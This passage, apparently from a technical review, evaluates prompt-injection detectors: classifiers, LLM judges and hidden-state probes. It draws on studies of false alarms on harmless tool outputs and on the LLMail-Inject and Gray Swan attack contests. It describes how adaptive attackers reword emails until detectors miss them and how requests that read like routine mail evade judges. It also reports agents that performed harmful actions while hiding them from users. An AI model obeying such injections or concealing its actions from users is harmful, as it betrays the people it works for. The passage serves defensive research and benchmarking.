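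The first Prompt Guard passed only 3 of these 339 sentences (0.88%), and ProtectAI v2 passed 56.6%. Li and Liu compare such scores with the 50% expected from random guessing, but a detector that never flagged anything would score 100%, because every sentence in NotInject is harmless. The scores are therefore informative only alongside a detection rate. Llama Guard 3, a larger safety model, passed 99.7% of NotInject but caught 28.3% of the attacks in Li and Liu's other tests.

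Their fix starts by feeding the trained classifier every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an injection, so any token the classifier flags reveals a bias. GPT-4o-mini then writes 1,000 harmless texts using random combinations of the flagged tokens, and Li and Liu retrain the classifier from scratch with these texts included. With the fix, the share of NotInject that PIGuard passed rose from 64.3% to 87.3%, and its detection rate rose from 76.0% to 77.4%.

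An intermediate result is relevant to Google's practice of generating many variants of each new attack. Li and Liu's public data contained few injections in formats such as emails, web pages and spreadsheet files, so they added 435 synthetic ones in 17 such formats. These made up less than 1% of the training set. They raised detection from 70.2% to 76.0%, but lowered the share of harmless NotInject texts that the classifier passed from 75.2% to 64.3%. Adding the extra harmless texts reversed this drop.

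The 87.3% probably overstates somewhat how well the fix works. Li and Liu used the same model and the same written instructions to produce the 1,000 training texts and the NotInject sentences, so the test resembles the training data even though the two share no sentences.

Over-defence also occurs in language models fine-tuned to resist injections, not only in separate classifiers. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports that inserting one trigger word into a harmless prompt can raise these models' false refusals by up to 50%.

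### Replaying known-correct tool calls

NotInject consists of short sentences, much like the questions people type into a chatbot, but an agent's detector mostly screens records, lists and confirmations that software produces. Zhuowen Liu (not the Liu who worked on PIGuard) tested detectors on that material.

For each task, AgentDojo includes a sequence of tool calls that solves it. Liu ran those calls in the benchmark's simulated environment, with no attack present and no language model involved, and recorded what each tool returned. This produced 339 outputs from 97 tasks (the match with NotInject's 339 sentences is a coincidence). Because no attack was present, all the outputs are harmless, and nobody has to judge whether a suspicious-looking one is really an attack.

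Liu then planted one of AgentDojo's published attacks everywhere that a task's environment allowed and ran the same calls again. Liu labelled an output injected if it differed from the clean run and harmless if it was identical. An earlier attempt had searched each output for the attack text, but AgentDojo rearranges line breaks when it formats tool outputs, so the search missed every copy of one multi-line attack. Those injections went into the harmless set, where a detector that correctly flagged them would appear to raise false alarms.

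Liu applied the same procedure to τ-bench, which simulates customer-service agents for a retailer and an airline. Its 675 tasks gave 1,533 harmless outputs. τ-bench has no built-in attacks, so Liu added attack instructions from the InjecAgent benchmark to product names, which an outside seller could plausibly write. This gave 584 injected outputs.

The third test was BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and programming answers with planted instructions. Its items are more like ordinary documents than tool outputs, and developers often use it to compare detectors. Liu used 1,200 clean items and 2,435 with planted instructions.

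The fifteen detectors included the most downloaded ones on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and newer ones designed for agents. Liu left out two that flagged every harmless software README in a preliminary check. The study also does not cover commercial detectors that run only on their owners' servers, such as Prompt Shields.

Both agent benchmarks are simulations, and real web pages and database responses are messier. The attacks are also fixed, published texts. An adaptive attacker would do better against all fifteen classifiers, so Liu treats the detection rates as upper bounds, though the false-alarm rates don't depend on the attacker.

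### A harmless password message

In one AgentDojo banking task, the user asks the agent to change a password and pay a bill. The password tool returns a record whose only field is the message "Password updated." PIGuard gives this record a score of 1.00, the highest possible, although it contains no instruction or text written by a stranger.

Liu assumes that when a detector flags a tool output, the system either drops the output or stops the task to ask a person. In this case, the agent might not learn that the password had changed, or the user might have to review a false alarm. Liu therefore counts a task as blocked if the detector flags any of its tool outputs.

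Counting this way gives a much higher false-alarm rate. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the harmless AgentDojo outputs, and the average task has about 3.5 such outputs. If every task had that many and the alarms were independent, about 71% of tasks would contain at least one false alarm. The measured figure was lower, at 59.8% (58 of 97 tasks), because the alarms cluster in certain tasks and some tasks involve fewer calls. ProtectAI v2 flagged a similar share of outputs and blocked 69.1% of tasks.

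False alarms would do less harm if the system only added a warning, as Claude Code's auto mode does, because they wouldn't necessarily stop the task. But a warning attached to nearly a third of all outputs would soon carry little information.

Raising PIGuard's threshold doesn't solve the problem, because harmless records like this one score as high as real attacks. In Liu's main AgentDojo comparison, PIGuard caught 73.1% of injections at its default threshold and flagged 20.0% of harmless outputs. When Liu raised the threshold until PIGuard flagged only 1% of harmless outputs, it caught 2.1% of injections (9 of 432). Its AUROC on the same data was a respectable 0.83, even though it missed nearly all the injections at the higher threshold.

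### Results on the three benchmarks

The table shows six of the fifteen detectors. The two middle columns use each detector's default threshold. The last three columns show the share of injections caught at a false positive rate of 1% on the same benchmark.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
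| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

Horizon-Labs, a 2026 detector trained on text resembling tool outputs, did best on both agent benchmarks. Prompt Guard 2 caught fewer injections but raised very few false alarms. PIGuard ranked first of the fifteen on BIPIA but thirteenth on AgentDojo.

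Liu used Kendall's rank correlation to measure how well the detectors' ranking on one benchmark predicts their ranking on another. The correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Between BIPIA and AgentDojo it was 0.01, so a detector that beat another on BIPIA had about an even chance of also beating it on AgentDojo. Between AgentDojo and τ-bench it was 0.28, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with only fifteen detectors.

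False alarms were more predictable. Detectors that flagged many harmless outputs on AgentDojo tended to do the same on τ-bench (correlation 0.67). But testing a detector on ordinary prose, such as company email, was a poor guide to its false alarms on these benchmarks. ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of harmless business emails and 0.5% of harmless web pages, compared with 30.1% of harmless outputs on AgentDojo and 66.9% on τ-bench.

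The 1% threshold on AgentDojo is not very precise. Liu's main comparison used three attack templates, and the totals imply that it counted the same 195 harmless outputs once for each template. A 1% false alarm rate therefore allows only about one distinct output, and a single odd record can shift the threshold a lot. PIGuard's result is poor wherever the threshold falls (Liu's 95% interval is 0.0–4.4%), but small differences between the leading detectors may not mean much. Liu also set each threshold using the test data, which an operator can't do in advance.

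Horizon-Labs's false positive rate of zero on AgentDojo is also uncertain. The test had only 339 clean outputs, so the true rate could be nearly 0.9%, and Horizon-Labs flagged 0.7% of the outputs on τ-bench.

### What the detectors had seen in training

*Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, Mozilla.ai's 2025 comparison of open guardrails, recommends PIGuard as a strong guardrail against indirect injection based on its high score on BIPIA, where it caught 96% of the injections in emails and 94% of those in tables. However, the harmless items in the comparison were chatbot prompts from another dataset, so every email and table contained an attack. A detector could have scored well just by recognising emails and tables.

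Liu used clean BIPIA emails, tables and code as the harmless items, and PIGuard flagged only 0.2% of them at its default threshold. Its training data, which its developers have published, better explains its performance. Liu searched the data and found 1,116 complete BIPIA items, including 65 of the 75 text attacks from the half of BIPIA intended for training and 31% of its clean emails.

PIGuard's training data contained none of the attacks from the test half. But both halves come from the same source, and BIPIA inserts the attacks into the same kinds of document. The 95.1% therefore shows that PIGuard can recognise new attacks when their source and the kinds of document are familiar.

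Liu used the same training data to check whether familiarity with the attack or with its setting matters more. PIGuard's developers had also trained it on 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short standalone prompts. Inside τ-bench's product records, PIGuard caught 52.1% of outputs containing one of those 53 attacks and 55.8% of outputs containing one of the other nine. Nine attacks are too few to measure a small effect, but a large benefit from training on the same wording would have shown up.

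Horizon-Labs is the opposite case. Its developers released the script that assembles its training data, and Liu searched the five datasets in it that contain injections in documents or tool responses. Liu found no attacks from BIPIA or InjecAgent and none of AgentDojo's templates. But the inputs have the same form as those in the agent benchmarks, with instructions planted in structured text. Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs that resemble its training inputs in form, and that overlap in the attack wording matters much less.

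The evidence for this is good but limited, because only those two detectors have enough published data to audit. The searches also find only exact copies, so they could miss a reworded attack. Sheltron and Prompt Guard 2 fit the explanation less well. Sheltron's developers trained it on agent inputs, but it caught only 20.1% of AgentDojo's injections. Prompt Guard 2 did fairly well on both agent benchmarks, although its documentation mentions no agent data. Meta penalized overfitting to harmless examples, which may have helped, but Liu didn't test that.

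Prompt Guard 2 may also have benefited from AgentDojo's attack templates, which openly address the model and tell it to set its instructions aside. Meta trained the classifier to recognise this kind of attack. Prismor, trained on collections of prompts, shows the same pattern more strongly. It caught 72.2% of AgentDojo's injections but only 15.2% of the plainer ones in τ-bench and 4.0% of those in BIPIA. Fomin reports that probes of a model's hidden states have a related problem, because they can learn to recognise which dataset an example came from.

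### Markup and field names

Liu tested whether changing a text's form changes detectors' scores by stripping the markup from harmless README files, which contain a lot of formatting code for tables, badges and links. PIGuard flagged 24.6% of the README samples with markup and 5.6% without it. For ProtectAI v2, the rate fell from 9.8% to 4.2%.

Tool outputs have field names instead, such as "message" in the password record. When Liu removed them from AgentDojo's outputs and left only the values, PIGuard's false-alarm rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it caught slightly more injections. Field names therefore caused many of its mistakes, possibly including the one on the password message.

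Sheltron accepts a label stating where a text came from. With the generic label, it falsely flagged 85.6% of outputs on τ-bench, which would make it unusable for an operator who overlooked this setting. Using the specific label for tool results cut false alarms to 4.4%.

These changes are easy to make, and anyone using these detectors at their default thresholds should probably try them, but they didn't make poor detectors good. At an FPR of 1%, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo's injections without field names, and ProtectAI v2 caught 13.2%. Using Sheltron's correct label even reduced its detection rate on AgentDojo, from 30.3% to 20.1%.

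### Two judges that know the user's request

To see how much knowing the user's request would help a detector, Liu prompted two general language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to act as judges. Each received the request and one tool output, and had to answer yes or no to whether the output tried to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for. Liu turned the probabilities of the two answers into a score:

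score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

At a false positive rate of 1%, the Qwen judge caught 57.4% of injections on AgentDojo and 54.3% on τ-bench. The Llama judge caught 55.3% and 78.3%. Llama's training data ends in December 2023, six months before AgentDojo's release, so it can't have memorised the attacks. Without any training for the task, the judges did far better on AgentDojo than most of the older classifiers, but worse than Horizon-Labs. They are much slower than a small classifier. Both judges are small models by current standards, and the study doesn't show how well a leading model would do.

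Giving the request to a small classifier didn't help in the same way. Sheltron has an input segment for the user's goal, although its documentation doesn't describe this use. When Liu filled it in, Sheltron's AUROC on AgentDojo rose from 0.86 to 0.91, but its detection rate at an FPR of 1% fell from 20.1% to 9.0%. On τ-bench, it began flagging 69.7% of harmless outputs.

A judge's performance also depends on how the question is worded, and Liu used only one wording. Fomin tried four with a Llama judge, which caught from 11% of indirect injections (FPR 1.4%) to 93% (FPR 18.9%). The wording that produced the 93% rate told the model to act as a security analyst. With that wording, the judge also flagged 91.1% of BIPIA's harmless emails, so it was largely failing to distinguish injections from ordinary mail.

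The choice of model matters in a similar way. In *CourtGuard*, Wu and Maslowski (2025) gave three small models the same judging instructions. Gemma 3 caught 95.7% of a sample of attack emails but passed only 58.5% of the harmless NotInject sentences as safe. Phi-4-mini caught 17.4% of the emails and passed 99.1% of the sentences.

### Injections that look like ordinary requests

All of AgentDojo's injections ask for consequential actions, such as sending money. BIPIA's injections are more varied, and Liu broke down the BIPIA results by the attacker's goal. Some injections change how the assistant does the user's own task, for example by making it answer in code. Others, called task-irrelevant, ask the assistant to do an unrelated and usually harmless job.

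Task-irrelevant injections were the hardest to detect. PIGuard caught 93% of them, as expected given its training on BIPIA. The first Prompt Guard caught 39%, and no other detector or judge caught more than 20%.

An injected request for an unrelated but harmless task contains nothing dangerous and need not mention the model's instructions, so it can read like an everyday email request. Such an injection may do little harm, but an attacker with a worse aim can also make a request sound routine, as in the invoice fraud that Sublime found in October.

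The judges had the user's request, which should help with this kind of attack. Their poor results may be partly due to Liu's instructions, which were to flag tasks the user hadn't asked for but ignore ordinary requests between people. A task-irrelevant injection can fit both descriptions. Liu suggests that asking the judges a different question might catch more of these injections but also raise more false alarms.

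Sheltron caught 87% of the injections that change how the assistant does the user's task, while the Qwen judge caught 1%. Of the attacks meant to run malicious code, Sheltron caught 16% and the judge 61%. An operator could use both, but their false alarms would add up, and most task-irrelevant injections would still get through. Liu therefore recommends combining detectors with limits on what the agent can do. According to Sheltron's documentation, the detector supplies a warning signal, and other software must still enforce permissions when the agent acts.

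## A public contest against an email assistant's detectors

Liu tested detectors on fixed attacks that weren't written to evade them. A determined attacker can find out which detector a company uses and keep rewriting an email until it gets through. Microsoft and researchers from ETH Zurich and ISTA, an Austrian research institute, set up a public contest called LLMail-Inject to measure how detectors cope with such attackers. From December 2024 to April 2025, competitors attacked a simulated email assistant, knowing which defences it had. The organisers' paper, *LLMail-Inject* (2025), reports 839 participants and 461,640 submissions, containing 208,095 unique prompts.

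The contest had two phases. In the first, 621 people in 224 teams made 370,724 submissions and competed for $10,000 in prizes. The second began in March 2025 with revised defences and $6,000 in prizes, and added 90,916 submissions.

### What a submission had to do

A competitor wrote an email to an imaginary user. The user then asked the assistant something routine, such as a request for a summary of recent emails about a project. The assistant could read the user's mail and send messages, and the competitor wanted it to send a particular message that the user had not requested. This took five steps:

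1. The assistant had to retrieve the competitor's email.
2. The email had to get past the defence.
3. The assistant had to call its email-sending tool.
4. It had to send the message to the right address.
5. The message had to have the right content.

Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) describes four levels of difficulty, which differed in how many emails the assistant read at once, where the competitor's email appeared among them, whether the assistant retrieved it by default, and whether the attack had to extract data from the user's inbox. The hardest attacks, which had to get their email retrieved and then extract data, resembled EchoLeak.

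The organisers tested each level with every combination of two language models and five defences, which made 40 challenges. One model was GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had trained to give some sources of instructions priority over others. The other was Phi-3-medium, a Microsoft model with downloadable weights. Both models are weak by current standards.

The two highest-scoring teams in the first phase each solved 36 of the 40 challenges. One team was a single person, who told Microsoft that he would have liked to read the assistant's replies, since a real attacker would test on their own account first. Hiding the replies made the contest harder than a real attack, but it was easier in that competitors could fail thousands of times without anyone investigating them.

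### The five defences

Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2024) describes the defences:

- Prompt Shields, Microsoft's text classifier, scores the incoming text.
- TaskTracker uses a linear probe on a model's hidden states to detect whether the retrieved text has shifted the model away from the user's task.
- An LLM judge reads the text and decides whether it contains an attack.
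- Spotlighting marks the untrusted text, for example with delimiters or by encoding it, so that the assistant can tell it apart from instructions.
- The last defence combines all four, so a single email has to evade everything at once.

Spotlighting is designed to make the assistant ignore injections. It does not flag them, so it has no recall, and the comparison of detectors covers only Prompt Shields, TaskTracker and the judge.

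### Where submissions failed

Because the public data record each step separately, it is possible to see where attacks broke down. Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, worked out how far submissions got across both phases:

| Furthest point reached | Share of submissions |
|---|---|
| The assistant never retrieved the email | 1.8% |
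| The defence detected the email | 49.7% |
| The email went undetected, but the assistant didn't call the tool | 46.8% |
| The assistant called the tool with the wrong address or content | 1.0% |
| The attack succeeded completely | 0.7% |

Getting past the defence was therefore far from enough for an attack to succeed. Nearly half of all submissions went undetected but had no effect, because the assistant carried on with the user's request. When an undetected email did trigger the tool, the attack succeeded completely about four times in ten.

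The 0.7% comes to roughly 3,300 successful submissions. The submissions include beginners' first tries and long runs of small variations on one idea, so the rate doesn't estimate how often a real attack would work. An attacker also needs only one success, so the number of tries it takes matters more than the share that fail.

### Classifier, probe and judge

*LLMail-Inject* gives the following recall for the three kinds of detector. The ranges for TaskTracker cover several variants of the probe.

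| Detector | Recall, first phase | Recall, second phase | Missed per 1,000 attacks, first phase | Missed per 1,000 attacks, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60–68% | 43–49% | 320–400 | 510–570 |
| TaskTracker | 76–95% | 90–99.8% | 50–240 | 2–100 |
| LLM judge | 99.4% | 96.5% | 6 | 35 |

In the first phase, the judge was clearly the best detector and the text classifier clearly the worst. In the second phase, the judge missed nearly six times as many attacks per thousand as before, and the best TaskTracker variant did better than the judge. The text classifier was again the worst, missing more than half of the attacks.

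The judge and the probe both rely on large language models, which can interpret the requests in an email. This gave them an advantage that has little to do with adaptive attackers.

Competitors needed an average of 89 attempts for a first success against the text classifier, 159 against TaskTracker and 506 against the judge. The numbers varied widely, and the averages exclude teams that never succeeded. Still, the detectors rank in the same order by first-phase recall.

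A rough calculation helps to explain the averages. If a detector has recall r and its mistakes are independent from one attempt to the next, then

chance that at least one of n attempts goes undetected = 1 − rⁿ

With a recall of 99.4%, the chance of at least one miss is about 95% after 500 attempts, and the first miss would come after about 167 attempts on average. The text classifier would miss an attack within the first three attempts on average, so most of the 89 attempts it took to beat it probably went into getting the assistant to act rather than into evading the classifier. Against the judge, avoiding detection was a large part of the effort.

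Real attempts aren't independent, so a competitor who learns from failures improves on these odds, and one who resubmits nearly the same text does worse. But the calculation shows why a recall above 99%, which would look excellent in a test on fixed attacks, doesn't stop someone who can keep trying.

How much 506 attempts would deter a real attacker depends on where the attacker makes them. If someone sent 506 emails to one company and the judge caught 99.4% of them, the security team would get about 500 alarms. But an attacker who can buy the same assistant could practise on a private account without setting off any alarms at the company.

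### Combining the detectors

The full combination had a recall of 99.8% in the first phase, the only phase for which *LLMail-Inject* reports combinations. Adding the classifier and the probe to the judge therefore cut missed attacks from about six per thousand to two.

That is a real gain, but it is smaller than it would be if the detectors failed independently. Multiplying their separate miss rates gives:

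- lowest estimate: 0.32 × 0.05 × 0.006 ≈ 0.01%
- highest estimate: 0.40 × 0.24 × 0.006 ≈ 0.06%

The combination missed about 0.2%, between 3 and 20 times as many as it would have if the detectors had failed independently. The ratio depends on which TaskTracker variant was in the combination and on rounding in the published figures. Either way, an email that fooled the judge was evidently more likely than average to fool the other two as well, which is the kind of shared failure that NIST warns about.

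One explanation is that all three detectors respond to some of the same features. An email that reads like normal correspondence and contains no explicit command has few suspicious words for a classifier to detect and little for a judge to flag, and it may not change the model's hidden states much. Competitors could also practise against each defence separately before trying the combination, so the attacks they submitted against the combination were not a random sample.

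A persistent attacker still has reasonable odds against a detector with 99.8% recall. Assuming again that attempts are independent, the detector has a 63% chance of missing at least one of 500 attempts and an 86% chance of missing at least one of 1,000.

### False alarms on Enron's email

The organisers calibrated the detectors to limit false alarms. In an appendix, they report that the full combination of detectors flagged 10% of the emails they tested from Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Investigators made its employees' mail public, and it has since become a standard source of real office correspondence.

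A 10% false-alarm rate is high for an email assistant. If a user asked for a summary of ten legitimate emails and the alarms were independent, the combined detectors would have a 65% chance of flagging at least one. If one email in a thousand contained an injection, as in the earlier example, about one alarm in a hundred would be real.

The combination raises an alarm whenever any of its detectors does, so its false positive rate can't be lower than that of its worst detector. Therefore, no single detector flagged more than 10% of the Enron emails. Adding the classifier and the probe to the judge raised recall by the last 0.4 percentage points, but also added any false positives that the judge alone would not have raised.

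Enron's employees wrote these emails more than twenty years before anyone used an AI assistant. Current office mail has more automated notifications and security notices, so the rate could be higher or lower today. But the emails are real and contain the requests and instructions that colleagues send one another every day, which makes them a better test than most.

Hashmi and colleagues found only 203 harmless test emails in the contest's public data, compared with more than 460,000 attack submissions.

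This imbalance matters to anyone who trains on the data. Hashmi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the contest's attacks and BIPIA, and it flagged 65.2% of the harmless sentences in Li and Liu's NotInject test. When they added part of NotInject to the training data, the classifier flagged 0.6% of the remaining sentences.

LLM judges can have low false-alarm rates. Hashmi and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini as a judge, without training it for the task, and it flagged only 1.5% of NotInject. It caught 75% of the attacks in a separate NVIDIA collection covering many kinds of agents and tools, so the high recall of the contest's judge may not be typical of LLM judges on other kinds of attack.

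### Evading the detector and persuading the assistant

Even when a detector caught an email, the contest recorded whether the assistant called the tool. This makes it possible to check whether the emails that evaded detection were also the ones that got the assistant to call it.

In the first phase, most submissions did not get the assistant to call the tool. It did so in about 34,000 of 183,000 detected submissions (19%) and about 7,200 of 180,000 undetected ones (4%).

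A plausible reason is that a forceful instruction is both more likely to be obeyed by the assistant and easier to detect. If the writer softens the instruction until it resembles ordinary mail, the detector is less likely to flag it, but the assistant is also more likely to treat it as ordinary mail. A competitor had to find wording that the assistant would follow as an instruction without the detector recognising it as one.

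The defences were more useful than their overall detection rate suggests. They caught about half of all the first-phase emails that the assistant retrieved, but 83% of those that triggered the tool. Many of the emails they missed contained injections that would have failed anyway, which illustrates Gupta and Tembey's distinction between the presence of an injection and its success.

Something other than softer wording may have caused the lower success rate. Spotlighting has no detector, so submissions to the spotlighting challenges presumably count as undetected, but spotlighting is itself meant to stop the assistant from calling the tool. Some undetected emails were probably weak attempts with no clear instruction. A fairer test would vary only how openly each attack gave its instruction, and measure both whether the attack was detected and whether the assistant obeyed it.

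The trade-off may also weaken as models improve. When developers train an assistant to ignore blatant commands in its email, those commands stop working whether or not a detector catches them, and the attacks that still work are those that resemble legitimate requests. OpenAI's account of injections that look like office correspondence suggests this has already begun. Hashmi and colleagues examined a sample of errors from the second phase by hand and found that 44% were attacks their detector had missed, especially ones that looked like normal scheduling.

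### The second phase

For the second phase, the organisers used data from the first to strengthen the defences, mainly by adding a blocklist of attacks that had already succeeded.

The organisers wanted the blocklist to catch paraphrases of known attacks as well as exact copies. A list of exact texts would have been even narrower than Google's point fixes. Catching paraphrases requires a measure of how closely a new email resembles a listed attack, and a cut-off for blocking it. A cut-off that requires too close a match lets reworded copies through, while one that is too loose blocks legitimate emails and attacks that merely share a subject with an old one. The organisers calibrated the blocklist on paraphrases of the successful submissions. Microsoft describes the result as "high-precision", meaning that whatever it blocks is very likely to be a copy of a known attack.

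The blocklist stops old attacks, and an operator can add an entry without retraining anything. It also changed the attacks that reached the other detectors, because returning competitors could no longer reuse what had worked in the first phase and had to devise new attacks.

Complete successes fell from 0.81% of submissions in the first phase to 0.34% in the second, according to Hashmi and colleagues, and the share that triggered the tool fell from 11.1% to 6.3%. It would be natural to credit the stronger defences, but the organisers changed too much at once for the phases to serve as a controlled comparison. Besides introducing the blocklist, they:

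- reused only two of the first phase's scenarios;
- upgraded Prompt Shields to its latest version and rewrote the judge's instructions;
- moved TaskTracker to newer language models;
- began to sanitise incoming text before the assistant read it;
- reworded the assistant's standing instructions and the user's request to discourage it from obeying emails.

The competitors changed as well. Some had months of practice, and the prize fund was smaller. Any of these differences could raise or lower a detector's recall. TaskTracker's improvement might come from the newer models or from attacks that were easier for it to detect. The text classifier's recall fell even though Microsoft had upgraded it, which suggests that the attacks had become harder for it to recognise. Separating the effect of the upgrade from the effect of the new attacks would require running both versions of the classifier on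 both sets of attacks.

Hashmi and colleagues examined the shift between phases from another direction. They trained simple word-based classifiers on first-phase submissions to predict how far each attack would get, then tested them on the second phase. They scored the results with F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are real) with recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

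When they trained and tested on random samples of the same data, F1 for predicting whether an email would get past the defence was 0.82. When they trained on the first phase and tested on the second, it fell to 0.46. F1 also fell from 0.53 to 0.08 for predicting whether the assistant would call the tool, and from 0.17 to zero for predicting complete success.

These results are a strong warning about testing on random splits, but changes in the attacks only partly explain them. The defences had changed too. The classifiers had in effect learned which emails would get past the old defences, and those emails might not get past the new ones. Among the emails that the assistant retrieved, predictions of which would evade the defence had an AUROC of 0.455 in the second phase, slightly worse than guessing.

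Hashmi and colleagues also conclude that later steps are easier to predict than earlier ones. Once the assistant had called the tool, F1 for predicting whether it used the right address was 0.94 even in the second phase. This is less convincing than it looks, because F1 is high whenever the outcome is common. Measured by AUROC, their classifier did worse at predicting the address (0.63) than at predicting whether an undetected email would trigger the tool (0.70), although F1 for the latter was only 0.05. Checking the address and content of an outgoing message is still a sensible precaution, because a monitor can compare them directly with what the user asked for.

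### Newer models and stronger attackers

In October 2026 the organisers revised their paper and added a replay of contest attacks on newer models. A replay can show whether old attacks still work, but not how a new model would fare against competitors who could adapt to it, because the emails were written for earlier models.

A later contest gives some evidence on that point, although it tested models' own resistance to injections, without the detectors used in LLMail-Inject. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week competition that Gray Swan ran. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios covering coding, computer use and other tools. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final reply.

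Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes against each model accumulated at a fairly steady rate throughout the competition, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked.

Participants could read the whole conversation before writing an injection and knew which action they had to trigger. Real attackers rarely know that much, and Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound on what a single injection can achieve. Participants could also choose which models to attack and reuse an attack that had worked elsewhere, so small differences between models may not mean much.

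Developers have since released several newer generations of models, and figures like these go out of date quickly. Gray Swan has therefore kept repeating the contest with new scenarios, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the AI company Reflection published with its model.

Other researchers have tested defences against adaptive attackers more directly. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reported that adaptive attacks beat twelve published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) found that such attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average against defences for web-browsing agents. In the same study, retraining one detector on the attack pages stopped the attacks completely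 but made the detector flag 39–77% of harmless pop-ups.

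## Probes that read a model's hidden states

TaskTracker uses a model's hidden states instead of the wording of an email, and it beat the text classifier in both phases of the LLMail-Inject contest. Several research groups have built similar detectors and reported near-perfect AUROCs. Experiments from 2026 suggest that a detector can achieve much of such a score without recognising injections.

### How a linear probe works

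A model has a separate hidden state for every token at every layer, and each usually contains thousands of numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score:

score = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

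A toy hidden state with only three numbers shows the arithmetic. Let w = (1.2, −0.5, 0.8), h = (0.9, 0.2, 1.1) and b = −1. Then:

- w·h = 1.08 − 0.10 + 0.88 = 1.86
- w·h + b = 0.86
- σ(0.86) ≈ 0.70

With a threshold of 0.5, the probe would flag this text.

Researchers find w and b by running the language model on labelled examples, saving its hidden states and fitting the probe to them, without changing the model. They usually fit the probe by minimising cross-entropy error, which is also used to train text classifiers.

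Probes need little extra computation because the model already computes its hidden states, and a probe adds only one multiplication per number in them. This suits them to the first stage of a two-stage check, where a probe screens everything and a slower classifier that needs more computation examines only what the probe flags. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites an earlier example of this design, a 2001 object-detection system in which a first layer that needed little computation rejected most of the negative examples.

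*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tested a probe on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for a different purpose, detecting dangerous conversations, such as those about chemical and biological weapons. The probe combined with a small separate classifier could outperform that classifier alone while using a hundredth of the computing power. The probe's errors were also less correlated with a classifier's errors than two classifiers' errors were with each other, which is useful because detectors often share failures.

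The main restriction is access, since only someone who runs the model can read its hidden states.

### TaskTracker

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, argue that trying to define what counts as an instruction, or as a malicious one, is too error-prone. They look instead for a change in the model after it reads outside text:

1. Give the model the user's request alone and save the hidden state at the last token.
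2. Give it the request together with the outside text and save the hidden state again.
3. Subtract the first from the second.
4. Score the difference with a linear probe.

difference = h(request + outside text) − h(request)

Users' requests vary widely and also affect the hidden state, so the subtraction gives the probe a reference point for each request. In both readings, the researchers also add a prompt asking the model to list the requests it is about to carry out, but they take the hidden state before it answers. Preliminary experiments on one model suggested that this prompt may be unnecessary.

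For training, Abdelnabi and colleagues paired questions with paragraphs of text and inserted a second, ordinary task, such as a trivia question, into some of the paragraphs. The test set included malicious instructions and jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat a model's safety training), none of which were in the training data. The probe still reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 on all six models, which ranged from 3.8 billion to 70 billion parameters.

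One experiment tested probes on ordinary text by phrasing the same questions either as requests to the model or as a natural part of an article, followed by their answers. On the smallest model, probes on two early layers barely distinguished the two versions (AUROC 0.62 and 0.58), but probes on later layers scored between 0.989 and 0.997. This is encouraging, but a colleague's request for a signed contract is a harder case than a question in an article, because it is a real instruction that isn't meant for the assistant.

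Harmless text full of requests was harder to distinguish from text with injections. The researchers asked a model to summarise 1,000 real chatbot conversations and used a variant of TaskTracker to measure how far its internal state moved. The average distance was 0.55 for ordinary clean text and 1.57 for text with injections. For the harmless conversations, it was 1.15 when the system prompt said only that the text was a conversation, and 0.54 when it strongly warned the model to ignore any instructions inside. False alarms can therefore depend on the wording of the system prompt as well as on the document.

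TaskTracker had an AUROC of 0.934 on a private set of about 13,000 harder examples, including long documents, code and synthetic emails. Microsoft's Prompt Shields, which had been trained on similar data, scored 0.959. After retraining on such data, TaskTracker reached 0.989. It requires two passes through the model, one of them short, but the model doesn't have to generate any text.

Abdelnabi and colleagues say it is unclear whether the probe detects the meaning of the new task or something more structural, such as instructions appearing in an unusual place. They note that the good results from early layers may point to structure.

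### Attention-based detection

Detectors can also measure a model's attention. Each layer contains many attention heads, and each head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens the model has read so far. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) found in *Attention Tracker* that when text contained an injection, certain heads gave less weight to the original instruction and more to the injected one. They call this the distraction effect.

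Their detector first selects the heads that show the effect. It compares 30 harmless sentences with the same sentences plus a simple attack, and keeps a head only if its attention to the original instruction passes this test:

(harmless mean − 4 standard deviations) > (attack mean + 4 standard deviations)

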